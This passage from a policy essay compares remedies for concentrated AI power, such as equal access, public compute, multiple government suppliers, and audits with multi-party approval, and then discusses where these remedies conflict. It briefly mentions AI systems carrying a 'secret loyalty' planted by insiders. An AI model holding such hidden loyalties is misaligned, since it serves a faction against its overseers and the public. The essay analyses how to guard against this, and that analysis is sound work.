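| Equal access and regulated prices | Strong, but may reduce investment | Strong against owners, weak against government orders | Could worsen it | Little effect |
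| Public compute | Little effect at its present size | Some help for researchers | Could worsen it | Little effect |
| Cooperative compute | Little effect at an affordable size | Some help for members | Little effect | Some help if members can dismiss managers |
| Allied compute | Little effect | Some help against foreign governments | Depends on the members | Little effect |
| Several government suppliers | Some help | Strong if a replacement is ready | Could worsen it | Some help if the other systems resist |
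| Audits, disclosure and multi-party approval | Little effect | Little effect | Some help | Strong if the approvers are independent |

Competition remedies do little about insiders, because a secret loyalty can begin in a small company as easily as in a large one, and audits and approvals have little effect on prices. A government worried about both insiders and prices would need both kinds of remedy. It could start with merger review and multi-party approval, because neither requires it to own hardware or set prices.

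### Where the remedies conflict

Goldstein and Salib point out that utility regulation and support for new competitors have opposing aims. Regulation accepts a dominant company and controls its behaviour, while support for competitors tries to end its dominance. A government could still use each at a different layer, for example by regulating access to data centres while encouraging competition between models.

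Equal access can conflict with safety. A strict duty to serve every customer would have prevented Anthropic from limiting Claude Mythos to selected partners. Regulators could allow refusals on security grounds, but a company could then use security as an excuse to exclude rivals. An independent reviewer would therefore have to assess its reasons.

Competition law can also obstruct collective action. Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify or expand antitrust exemptions so that data producers can bargain together. Any exemption should be narrow, whether it covers data producers or developers that want to slow down together, because companies could use meetings held under it to discuss prices.

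If a government has several AI suppliers, no single company can cut it off, but a company's refusal to take part in abuse also has less effect. When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to other developers. Limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons are more reliable in law than in one company's contract because the law would bind every supplier.

Public compute raises the same difficulty more directly, because the government becomes an owner. In spring 2025 the National Science Foundation, which leads the NAIRR pilot, cancelled more than 1,000 research grants that no longer matched the administration's priorities, many of them on diversity or misinformation. A government could withdraw compute from critics in the same way, or redirect a large public cluster to surveillance. The danger would be greatest with a single national AI project, which Forethought recommends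 avoiding unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

A legislature could reduce the danger by funding public compute for several years at a time and letting reviewers whom ministers can't dismiss decide who gets it. The reviewers could publish every large award and refusal, and applicants could appeal to a court. These protections would cost little at the NAIRR pilot's current size, but they would be harder to add after a government had built a cluster large enough to run much of its own administration.
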